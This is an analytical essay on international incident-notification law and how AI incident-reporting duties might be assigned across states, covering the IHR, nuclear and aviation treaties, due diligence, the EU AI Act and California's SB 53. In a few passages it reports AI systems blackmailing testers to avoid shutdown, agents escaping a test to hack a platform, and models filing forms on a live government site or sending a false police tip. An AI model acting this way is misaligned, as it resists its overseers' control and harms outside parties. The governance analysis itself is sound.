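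The 2024 amendments created a States Parties Committee for the Implementation of the IHR, which was due to hold its first meeting in Geneva from 31 August to 2 September 2026. *Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee Risks Compromising States Parties' Oversight* (Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar, 2026) quotes the draft terms of reference for that meeting. They describe "a forum and a community of practice" where states would exchange good practices on subjects such as financing, border health and the handling of acute events. The draft mentions "adherence" to the Regulations only for provisions "of an administrative nature", which don't obviously include the duty to notify outbreaks on time.

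Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar object for a different reason. They want the committee to supervise WHO as well as states, particularly on fair access to medicines, and they fear that experts chosen with the secretariat's help will set its agenda. Their concern is reasonable, because a poor country may feel that it reported an outbreak as agreed and received little help in return. But stronger supervision of WHO would not make an unwilling government report an outbreak.

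There are good reasons to leave out punishment. If a late report brought a fine, a government that had already missed the deadline would have a reason to keep hiding the event. A fine would also fall hardest on countries that report late because they have few doctors and laboratories. These reasons are much weaker for a government that deliberately conceals an outbreak. The committee could treat the two cases differently without imposing penalties, for example by asking a government to explain publicly why it did not answer a verification request. The draft's list of tasks does not provide for this.

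### Who is bound in December 2026

The 2024 amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, after 11 states had rejected them and two had entered reservations. The figure of 182 states on WHO's website is now out of date. Shideed and Barragán Montes, in *Update from the World Health Organization*, slides by two WHO officials from after Palestine's accession in December 2025, give this breakdown:

| Version in force | States |
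|---|---|
| With the amendments of 2014, 2022 and 2024 | 184 of 197 |
| With those of 2014 and 2022 | Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, Czech Republic, Israel, Italy, Philippines, United States |
| With those of 2014 only | Iran, Netherlands, New Zealand, Slovakia |

Canada has since changed its position, which brings the total for the full text to 185. The total may be slightly higher, because any of the four countries in the last row that did not reject the 2024 amendments by March 2026 became bound in September 2026. These countries had until March because they never accepted the shorter deadlines of 2022, so the older rules still applied to them.

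A state that rejects amendments remains bound by the earlier version, and it can withdraw its rejection at any time. States not bound by the full text do not need a National IHR Authority, for instance, but the core duty to notify is the same in all three versions.

The United States is the most prominent state to reject the 2024 IHR amendments. Kennedy and Rubio (2025) announced the rejection in *Joint Statement by Secretary of Health and Human Services Robert F. Kennedy* on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. President Trump had ordered withdrawal from WHO that January, and the one-year notice period ended in January 2026. Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would also leave WHO.

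A state can leave WHO without leaving the IHR. Phelan and Gostin treat WHO membership and State Party status as separate matters with separate procedures. States outside WHO can be parties, and WHO's overview counts 196 parties but only 194 members. The US government seems to have taken the same view. According to *USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations*, a report by the Italian news agency 9colonne, the State Department held that the amendments would bind the country unless it formally rejected them, even though it was leaving WHO. The WHO officials' slides still list the United States and Argentina as parties.

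The IHR have no exit clause for WHO members. Article 64 lets a non-member that has become a party withdraw on six months' notice. A former member could try to use this clause, although it seems to have been written for states that joined the IHR without being WHO members. Until the United States withdraws from the IHR, it has a party's duties but no vote in the Health Assembly, which can change those duties. If a laboratory in Texas found a new subtype of influenza in a farm worker, the US government would still have to notify WHO.

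## Which state do other treaties bind, the one where harm begins or the one where it occurs?

Most comparable rules bind the state where the harm begins, or the state that controls its source. Aviation is the main exception. The state where an aircraft crashes must notify other countries and investigate, and the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built must help, as must the operator's country. This matters for AI because lawyers have mainly tried to apply due diligence to it, a duty that does not bind the state where the harm occurs.

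### Nuclear accidents and the state that controls the source

A reactor at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. In response, governments adopted the IAEA's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986) that September, and it took effect a month later. The convention has 136 parties, including WHO, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

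The duty to notify starts when an accident releases, or probably will release, radioactive material, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in a way that could matter for another state's safety. The responsible state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA, and any states the release may physically affect, what happened, when and where. It must then promptly send any information it has that could help those states protect themselves, such as weather forecasts and measurements of the release.

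Unlike the IHR, the convention gives the government no separate assessment period before the duty to notify begins, which makes the duty stricter as written. But it also sets no limit in hours, so it is harder to show that a government was late.

This duty falls on the state whose own facility or activity had the accident, or which has jurisdiction or control over the people or companies involved. That is usually the state where the release began, but the convention also covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located" and radioactive power sources in space. Suppose a satellite that Country A operates breaks up over Country D and scatters radioactive debris. A would have to notify D. The convention would not require D to tell anyone, although the IHR probably would if the debris could make people ill.

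The cause of an accident has little effect on the duty to notify. A state must report the "assumed or established cause" if it has that information, but it must not delay notification to find out. The word "accident" does leave some doubt about whether sabotage is covered. The kind of source matters much more, because the duty covers only listed sources, which are reactors of any kind and civilian-sounding activities such as fuel storage, waste management and work with medical isotopes. Nuclear weapons are not listed, and a state "may" give notice of accidents involving unlisted sources but does not have to.

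The larger weakness is that the duty to report depends on somebody knowing whose accident it is. If radiation appears in a country and nobody can trace it, the convention doesn't identify a state that must report. Sweden was in roughly this position for several hours in 1986. The drafters seem to have understood the problem, because the IAEA must, on request, study the feasibility of radiation monitoring in a non-nuclear country that borders a nuclear state outside the convention. But the convention doesn't require the non-nuclear country to monitor.

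The convention has stricter rules for settling disputes than the IHR. If two parties cannot settle a disagreement within a year, either can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless one of them has opted out.

### The state of origin

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) contain a more general version of the same idea. The Commission is a group of legal experts that drafts and clarifies international law for the UN. Its articles cover lawful activities, such as running a dam or a chemical works, that could cause significant physical harm in another country.

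The articles bind the "state of origin", meaning the state with the activity on its territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control. Before it authorises the activity, it must have the risk assessed. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm abroad, it must inform the states at risk and wait up to six months for their reply. If an emergency happens anyway, it must notify them without delay. A neighbour that suspects a danger may ask the state of origin to follow this procedure, but the articles do not oblige the neighbour to look for harm or report it.

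The threshold is fairly low. Coco and Dias (2024) explain in *Handle with Care* that "significant" harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious, and that a small chance of disaster counts, as does a large chance of lesser harm. The worse the possible harm, the more care the state must take. A state must also keep up with technology, so it can't rely indefinitely on what its regulators knew when they granted a licence.

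The cause of the harm matters only in that it must be a human activity, so a natural outbreak or a volcanic eruption would not trigger the duty, however badly it affected neighbouring states.

These articles are not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), who led the Commission's work on the subject, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the General Assembly only "took note" of them. The International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on the articles. The central duty of prevention still has support in customary law, the rules that bind states because they consistently follow them and regard them as law. That support is strongest for pollution. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which concerned fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged land in the United States,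 the tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another.

### From a minefield to a hacked pipeline

The best-known case on due diligence arose in 1946, when two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it found Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The court held that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate another state's rights.

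The facts of the case are closer to the IHR than its later use suggests. The harm happened in Albania's own waters, it didn't matter who laid the mines, and Albania was at fault for failing to warn. But the duty covers only what a state "knowingly" allows, so Albania would not have breached it if it had been excusably ignorant of the mines. The IHR, by contrast, require a state to build the surveillance that makes such ignorance less likely.

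Lawyers have since applied the principle to hacking. As Coco and de Souza Dias explain in *Cyber Due Diligence* (2021), states must use their best efforts to prevent, halt and redress foreseeable cyber harms that come from or pass through their territory. The duty applies whoever caused the harm, which makes it attractive when nobody can prove that a government was behind an attack. After ransomware hit the Colonial oil pipeline in the United States in May 2021, President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that the Russian authorities had "some responsibility to deal with this" because the criminals were apparently in Russia.

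Due diligence sets no deadline for this. A state has to take reasonable steps once it has the required knowledge, but governments disagree about what knowledge is required. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023), which draws on a Chatham House meeting of officials and experts, describes the positions. New Zealand would require actual knowledge of the malicious activity. The Czech Republic, Norway, Romania, Sweden and Switzerland accept that a state can be responsible if it *should* have known. Japan regards a credible notification from another state as enough.

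In practice, then, the duty of the state of origin may begin only after the affected state has noticed the harm, traced it abroad and complained. Due diligence does not require the affected state to do any of this. It seems to rely on affected states reporting harm voluntarily, and the history of outbreak reporting gives some reason to doubt that they will.

### What happens after a plane crash

In civil aviation, the Chicago Convention of 1944 requires the state where an accident occurs to open an inquiry in certain circumstances, including when someone dies or is seriously injured. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, adopted Annex 13 to the convention in 1951 to set out the detailed procedure. The current text is ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024).

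Suppose an aircraft that a Brazilian company designed and assembled crashes in Nepal. An Irish leasing company has entered it on the Irish register and leased it to an airline based in Kenya. Under Annex 13, five roles fall to four countries:

| Role | Country | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| State of occurrence | Nepal | Notify the others, protect the evidence, investigate |
| State of registry | Ireland | Send relevant information about the aircraft and crew |
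| State of the operator | Kenya | The same, and details of dangerous goods on board |
| State of design and state of manufacture | Brazil | The same as Ireland |

Nepal must notify the other three countries "with a minimum of delay", and ICAO too if the aircraft is a jet or weighs more than 2,250 kg. It must not delay the notice because details are missing. Once they receive it, Ireland, Kenya and Brazil must send what they know as soon as possible. Each may appoint a representative to take part in the investigation and, for larger aircraft, must appoint one if Nepal specifically asks. According to ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, a country that lost many citizens in the crash can also send an expert, who may visit the site and see the factual information that Nepal releases.

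Under Annex 13, notification can also go the other way, because either side might learn of an incident first. If a flight comes close to disaster over Nepal and only the crew notices, Nepal cannot report it, so the state of registry or of the operator must notify Nepal and the states of design and manufacture. None of the origin-based rules has an exact equivalent, because they rest on the assumption that the state of origin will know first.

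The annex also covers a state that does nothing. If Nepal neither investigates nor delegates the investigation, another participating state may ask in writing to take over. If Nepal doesn't answer within 30 days, that state should proceed with the information it has. A similar rule applies to publication. According to IFALPA and IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the pilots' and airlines' associations, a participating state can ask to release a statement about the safety issues if the investigating state is slow to publish its report. If it gets no reply within 30 days, it may release the statement after coordinating with the other participants. These are recommendations and do not give anyone access to wreckage in Nepal, but under them a government cannot block everything by failing to answer.

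Annex 13 is nearly source-agnostic. A crash counts as an accident whether the weather, a pilot or a faulty part caused it. Injuries do not count if they have natural causes or if people inflict them on themselves or others, so a stabbing on board is a police matter. A bomb that breaks the fuselage would qualify because of the structural damage, and the investigator would have to alert the security authorities immediately. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, and it must remain separate from any proceedings to assign blame.

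A state can depart from most of the annex if it tells ICAO that its own rules differ, but it cannot opt out of the Chicago Convention's basic duty to hold an inquiry.

### Harm that leaves, and an event that appears

Due diligence binds a state because harm leaves its territory, while the IHR bind a state because an event appears there. A single country can be in both positions. The country that exported the contaminated batter mix, for example, would also have had to report barium in a factory on its own territory. Due diligence requires the state of origin to control somebody, by licensing a plant or stopping a hacker, whereas the IHR require the affected state to notice that something is wrong and tell others.

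All else being equal, I expect honest reports to come more easily from an affected state than from a state of origin. A state of origin that reports early may supply evidence against itself, since the same facts can show that it failed to take care. France and Switzerland, among others, hold that a state harmed by another's failure of due diligence in cyberspace may respond with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps to make a state comply. An affected state usually faces less of this risk, although it may lose trade and tourists if it reports.

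 The larger practical difference is that nobody can apply an origin-based rule without knowing, or at least suspecting, where the harm came from.

| Rules | State that must act | Trigger | How fast | Does the cause matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHR | Where the event appears | An event that may be an international health emergency | 24 hours after assessment | No |
| Nuclear convention | The state whose facility or activity it is, or which has jurisdiction or control | A release that may cross a border and matter for another state's safety | "Forthwith" | Only listed nuclear sources count |
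| Transboundary harm articles | State of origin | A lawful activity that risks significant physical harm abroad | Before authorisation; without delay in an emergency | It must be a human activity |
| Due diligence in cyberspace (status disputed) | The state that the operation comes from or passes through | The state knows, or perhaps should know, of the operation | Reasonable steps, no deadline | Not who did it, but the link to the territory must be known |
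| Annex 13 | State of occurrence first, then registry, operator, design and manufacture | An accident or serious incident | "With a minimum of delay" | Hardly, apart from excluded injuries such as assaults |

### How lawyers apply due diligence to AI

*Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security article from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, makes the argument most directly relevant to agents. It says that when states allow companies to develop or deploy AI agents on their territory, international law "arguably" requires those states to take care to prevent or reduce harm to other states and to companies and individuals abroad. This duty would cover harm from both malfunction and misuse.

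In the earlier example of the agent that cancels hospital appointments, this would bind Country A, where the developer built the agent, and Country B, where the travel firm deployed it. Country C, which hosts the computers, might have a duty under the cyber version once it knew what was running there. Country D, where the hospital is, would be entitled to have those countries take care but would have no duty of its own.

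Coco and Dias reach a similar conclusion from two duties. Under the Corfu Channel principle, a state must act if it knows or should know that someone is using AI on its territory to violate another state's rights. Their example is a state that lets its companies use facial recognition abroad on ethnic groups the software was not trained to recognise. Under the broader duty to prevent transboundary harm, a state must take care as soon as a risk exists, even if nobody yet knows of a particular misuse.

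Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states must regulate AI development because it might cause human extinction. They base this duty on the right to life and the precautionary principle rather than on territory. The right to life obliges states to protect people as well as not to kill them. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delay when the harm could be irreversible. The three accept that nobody knows the probability of extinction, but consider any risk above zero enough to create the duty.

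This argument goes further than the others and is less secure. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the precise content of the precautionary principle. Human rights duties also mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction, so extending them to people abroad requires further argument. That extension is easier to justify for extinction, which would also kill the state's own population. The case is much weaker for a hospital in Country D, where the harm may be serious but is local and reversible.

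### A disputed duty and an unpredictable agent

States disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. A UN group of government experts adopted it in 2015 only as a voluntary norm. By 2023 more than 25 states regarded it as a legal obligation, while Argentina, Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States doubted or denied that it was one. The sceptics have some good arguments. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* notes that Albania had conceded the principle in the Corfu Channel case, so the parties never argued it. In a later case, on genocide in Bosnia, the International Court of Justice declined to decide whether a general duty of prevention exists.

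Coco and de Souza Dias reply that the dispute is partly about a label. They argue that even without a single rule called "cyber due diligence", a state has duties under human rights law, the laws of war and other existing rules, and that these apply online unless states agree otherwise. This is persuasive for harms those rules already cover, but it doesn't settle the general case, because the sceptics question whether two of the main rules, the Corfu Channel principle and the duty to prevent transboundary harm, apply online. Only Costa Rica and Norway had cited that duty in a cyber context.

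This legal disagreement may matter less in practice. The United States denies that it has a general obligation, but believes that a state must take reasonable steps once another state notifies it of harmful activity coming from its territory. A government that accepts this for hacking would find it awkward to ignore a similar notification about an AI agent.

The Commission's articles also cover only physical effects, while much of the harm agents do is not physical. Coco and Dias point to cases where states have recognised other losses, such as anxiety about possible nuclear damage and the cost of moving a population. These losses seem rather close to physical danger, so the cases give limited support for treating copied medical records the same way.

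Unpredictability raises a different problem because, as the Just Security article concedes, states are usually responsible for foreseeable harm, and an agent may do something nobody foresaw. Coco and Dias argued in 2021 that this unpredictability is itself well known. A state that knows AI systems fail in unfamiliar situations should expect failures, even if it can't say which ones. Their argument has become stronger since. The Just Security article cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in testing to avoid being shut down. A government whose own companies publish such results can hardly claim that harmful behaviour by agents is unimaginable.

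The reply supports general precautions, such as testing before release and human oversight of risky tasks. It is less convincing for a particular accident. Due diligence requires effort and does not guarantee a result, so Country A could take every reasonable precaution and breach nothing, even if the agent still cancelled the appointments. Even if A had been careless, Coco and Dias think a breach arises only once the harm has happened. Under the duty to prevent transboundary harm, they think it arises only if A also fails to compensate the victim.

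Stricter duties for the state of origin also have a drawback, because a government might have to monitor a great deal of private computing to learn about every dangerous agent on its territory. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* warns that authoritarian governments could use a duty to monitor networks as a pretext for surveillance. A duty to report harm that has already appeared in a hospital or a bank would require much less monitoring.

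### What Annex 13 adds

Rules can bind both the state where an accident occurs and the states the machine comes from, as Annex 13 does. Under this model, Country D would notify the others and investigate what happened at the hospital, while Countries A and B would supply what only they could get, such as the agent's design and records from the developer and the travel firm. Country C has no direct counterpart among the five aviation roles, but the annex also requires any other state to provide relevant information when the investigating state asks for it.

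This arrangement took time to develop. In 1962 ICAO's Assembly urged states to report accidents to the aircraft's state of manufacture, and an amendment adopted in 1965 gave that state rights and obligations of its own. The reason was that an accident in one country may reveal a fault in every aircraft of the same type. The argument is at least as strong for AI, since thousands of copies of one model can be running at once. It also partly explains what Country D's report would add to what the developer already knows, because a developer may have complete records of its agent's actions and still not know that a hospital lost its appointments.

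The 2024 edition of ICAO's Annex 13 extends this model to certain remotely piloted aircraft from 26 November 2026. For these aircraft, investigators must have access to the remote pilot station and its data link as well as the wreckage. The state of occurrence is still the state where the accident happens, even if the pilot was in another country. An AI rule could likewise define "within its territory" by where the agent's actions take effect rather than where its computers are.

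The comparison with aircraft is weakest on identification. An aircraft carries registration marks and a serial number, and its wreckage usually stays where it fell, so Nepal knows within hours which governments to call. Country D may see only strange activity on a hospital's computers, with nothing to show whose software caused it. The remote-piloting rules also apply only to aircraft that are certified or whose operators hold an authorisation, and many AI agents would have no equivalent of either.

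The IHR avoid this difficulty because a state notifies WHO and doesn't need to know who else is responsible. Annex 13 relies on the state knowing whom to notify, but once Nepal knows, the manufacturer's government sends it information that the IHR would not oblige that government to send.

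## Whom do AI incident rules bind today?

AI has no equivalent of the IHR or of Annex 13. The AI incident rules in force in December 2026 mostly bind companies, usually AI developers. Under some of these rules, the location of an incident matters, mainly because it determines which authority receives the company's report. A government that learns of an AI incident usually has no duty to tell other governments, and the main exception applies only inside the European Union.

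Much of the detail comes from the EU's AI Act, which puts reporting duties on "providers", roughly the companies that develop an AI system or model and offer it under their own name. The Act classes some uses of AI as "high-risk", such as in hiring or running critical infrastructure. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the most capable models. The last row of the table covers the GDPR, a data protection law that puts the reporting duty on a different party.

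| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Trigger | Deadline | Link to territory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Authority of the member state where the incident occurred | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The system is on the EU market, and the incident occurs in a member state |
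| AI Act, Article 75(1a) | Provider of a high-risk system that runs on its own general-purpose model or forms part of a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office | Serious incident | As in Article 73 | The system is on the EU market |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The model is on the EU market |
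| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's authority over the developer |
| GDPR | Organisation that controls personal data | National data protection authority | Breach of personal data, whatever the cause | 72 hours | The organisation is in the EU, or serves or monitors people there |

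### Harm from high-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act applies to any provider that places an AI system on the EU market or puts it into service in the EU, wherever the provider is based (Article 2, in the amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An American developer with European customers therefore has the same duties as a French one.

DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49). An incident or malfunction of an AI system qualifies if it leads, directly or indirectly, to

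- the death of a person or serious harm to someone's health,
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This list covers more kinds of harm than the IHR, which deal only with disease. But the definition requires that the harm has already happened, whereas an event under the IHR can be something that might make people ill. The AI Act also requires that an AI system led to the harm. Officials who find that several hundred hospital appointments have vanished can't tell whether the Act applies until they know what kind of software was responsible.

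The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the reporting rule as it stood on 27 July 2026. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after it or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

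The 15-day limit in Article 73 prevents a provider from gaining time by investigating slowly. Article 6 of the IHR is weaker on this point because its 24 hours start only when the government finishes its own assessment. A provider may still gain a great deal of time under Article 73 if nobody connects the harm with its system.

The member state where the incident occurred has duties too. Its market surveillance authority, a regulator that checks products on sale, must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. National authorities must also immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. This notification duty is the closest that AI law comes to the IHR, because a state must tell an international body about something that happened on its territory. The duty as worded even covers incidents that an authority discovers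 without a company's help. But Article 73 doesn't require states to build the capacity to discover incidents, so their authorities will probably forward what companies tell them.

Article 73 makes an exception for AI in medical devices, where it covers only breaches of fundamental rights because separate EU rules already deal with injuries from devices. When it is unclear where an incident occurred, the Commission's draft guidance would use the business location of the deployer, the organisation using the system, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). There would then always be an authority to report to, though it might be far from the people harmed.

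### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the reporting duty takes effect. Six days earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force. The law postpones the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). One of these obligations, an assessment of effects on fundamental rights, will apply only from 2 December 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

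Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act from these obligations. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, count it as binding and in force. But it probably has little practical effect yet, because a duty about high-risk systems is hard to enforce before the other rules on those systems apply.

The Omnibus also added Article 75(1a), which has some providers report incidents to the AI Office instead of the member state where the incident occurred. These include companies whose high-risk system runs on a general-purpose model they developed themselves, except in critical infrastructure and several other fields. The AI Office must then promptly inform the member state where the provider or its legal representative is located.

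Suppose an American company with its legal representative in Ireland sells a system, built on its own model, that ranks emergency calls. The system misjudges several calls in Portugal, and people die. The company would have reported to the Portuguese authority under Article 73, but under Article 75(1a) it reports to the AI Office, which must tell Ireland. Article 75(1a) doesn't require anyone to tell Portugal, although the AI Office may well do so. Portuguese officials would know about the deaths but might not know that an AI system had contributed.

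A good argument for the change is that a company selling one system in 27 countries can deal with one specialised office, which can compare incidents across all of them. But the change could have been made without leaving out the affected state, by requiring the AI Office to send the same information to both Ireland and Portugal.

### The most capable models

In the earlier example, the agent that cancelled hospital appointments was recovering refunds for a travel firm. That isn't a high-risk use, so Articles 73 and 75(1a) would not apply. Article 55 might apply, because it depends on the model, not on how a customer uses it.

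Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models capable enough to pose a "systemic risk" in the EU. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, their providers must track serious incidents and report relevant information "without undue delay". The wording of Article 55 doesn't limit this duty to incidents in the EU, so a company with a model on the EU market might have to tell the AI Office about deaths in Brazil, but the article wouldn't require anyone to tell the Brazilian government.

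The Commission's reporting template states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Notification under the IHR is not an admission either, and for the same reason. A company that expects its report to be treated as an admission will consult its lawyers before filing it.

"Without undue delay" is about as vague as "forthwith" in the nuclear convention. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies sign voluntarily, is more precise. Signatories must send a first report within

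- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach,
- ten days for a death, and
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) gives OpenAI and Google as examples of signatories. The five-day category is the most relevant to agents that break into computers, but the Act's own definition doesn't mention cybersecurity. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that the Commission, in non-binding guidance, regards such breaches as serious incidents.

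It is also unclear how the Act applies to models still in testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers are unsure how the exemption applies when a model escapes a closed test and attacks real systems. The summary of *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies that even models they never release may fall under the Act. Lawyers also disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the best-known escape of 2026, in which its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

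The Commission and national authorities began enforcing much of the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on their recent incidents, including how many there had been and where the EU was affected, according to Uuk. A health ministry would normally expect its own hospitals to answer the second question. The Commission asked the developers, which suggests that European governments have no comparable way to find out for themselves.

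### California and the US government

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain that the law covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

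None of these four categories requires the harm to occur in California, so a death abroad counts as much as one in Sacramento. The duty to report falls on the developer, and the state can enforce it because many of the leading developers have their headquarters there. SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to pass reports on to the federal government and other state bodies, but makes no provision for foreign governments. That is understandable, since a US state doesn't normally conduct foreign policy, but the first government to learn of an incident may then have no established way to warn the country where people are in danger.

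New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will apply from the start of 2027. They use essentially the same definition as SB 53 but set a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

No federal law clearly requires companies to report these incidents, according to Fischer and Presta. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force nevertheless announced in October 2026 that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force also put an official in charge of designing a process for this. The announcement followed Anthropic's disclosure that one of its models, which was supposed to fill in a practice form, had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. In the same month, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two federal security agencies published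 voluntary practices, with channels for reporting incidents and near misses.

Hoefer explains that under these practices, a "control incident" occurs when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and so undermines the limits its operator has set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The definition excludes cases where an agent misbehaves mainly because an attacker has fed it hidden instructions, which the agencies treat as a different problem.

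This definition takes almost the opposite approach to the IHR. Classifying an event requires knowing why the agent acted as it did, which usually only the developer can find out. The definition suits its purpose of learning how controls fail, and it captures near misses that the EU's rule leaves out. It would be of little use to a hospital, which sees the same cancelled appointments whether or not an attacker directed the agent.

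### Duties on the organisation that suffers the harm

Some older laws do give the reporting duty to the organisation where the damage appears. Under the GDPR, an organisation that controls personal data must notify its national data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Breaches include accidental or unlawful loss or alteration of data. If the hospital in the example were in the EU, it would probably have to report the lost appointments, and it could do so without knowing that an AI agent was involved.

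India's cyber incident rules are similar but require faster reporting. Organisations must report to CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, within six hours. Schwab and colleagues found that India now lists AI-assisted exploitation of software flaws among the events that must be reported. South Korea's voluntary financial guidelines ask banks and other financial companies to tell their supervisor immediately if an AI incident that could threaten the financial system has occurred or may occur. These guidelines are unusual in covering harm that hasn't happened yet.

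These laws are nearly source-agnostic and follow the place of effect more closely than SB 53 or Article 55, but they bind organisations rather than states. Each is also triggered by the kind of event its own field deals with. As Schwab and colleagues point out, even a serious AI incident may not trigger any duty if it involves no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction.

Duties of this kind also depend on the victim noticing. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer. The police had received the tip months before, but that did not mean they knew an AI system had sent it. The developer's records were essential here, even though the effect was entirely in Philadelphia.

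### What twenty other jurisdictions require

Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of the EU and 19 countries that are important markets or regional rule-makers but have no frontier AI developer of their own. These places are the most likely to encounter AI systems that others built. The survey excludes the United States and China and covers rules as of the end of July 2026.

The survey found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting serious incidents. Under the survey's scheme, a reporting duty is enforceable only if it has a body that receives the report, an event that triggers it, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report.

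| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Jurisdictions with no reporting duty of their own | 10 of 20 |
| Provisions that set a deadline in hours or days | 6 of 27 |
| Provisions that state no consequence for failing to report | 19 of 27 |
| Provisions with both a deadline and a consequence | 3 of 27 |
| Provisions that bind providers and are in force | 3 of 27, all in the EU |

The ten jurisdictions without a duty of their own include France and Germany, where EU law applies directly. The other eight are Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. Australia had only two provisions on reporting, and its guidance for providers wasn't binding. It has been planning tougher rules since the Medicare breach.

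Most of the 27 provisions name a body to report to but leave the trigger, the deadline or both undefined. Many use phrases such as "promptly" or "in a reasonable timeframe" instead of a number of hours or days. Outside the EU and its members, no rule links a defined level of severity to a deadline, and no jurisdiction in the survey has a binding duty to report near misses. The EU's Code of Practice mentions near misses but largely leaves providers to judge which ones matter enough to report.

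The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a record of an expert meeting in London in December 2025, describes the same confusion. It reports disagreement over whether an incident requires proven damage and whether it should include deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended. The second disagreement resembles the one over deliberate releases in the IHR negotiations, because a rule that covers only malfunctions would make the duty depend on intent.

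Eight of the survey's 27 provisions place a duty on a public authority, but none of the eight requires a government to inform another country. This is the survey's most relevant finding for a territorial duty. Six of the eight only promise or permit a reporting system that doesn't operate yet. The other two, in Brazil and Japan, require public bodies to report to another part of the same state. Brazil's courts, for example, must report harmful events involving generative AI within 72 hours.

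The survey probably understates what governments could learn about AI incidents. It looked for rules connected with general-purpose AI, so a country with "no duty" may still have general laws on data breaches or cyber-attacks that would bring some AI incidents to light. Switzerland, for instance, has both kinds of law. But without an AI rule, nobody in those countries is responsible for recognising that several odd reports involve the same model. Across the twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found no body whose function is to combine reports from different providers.

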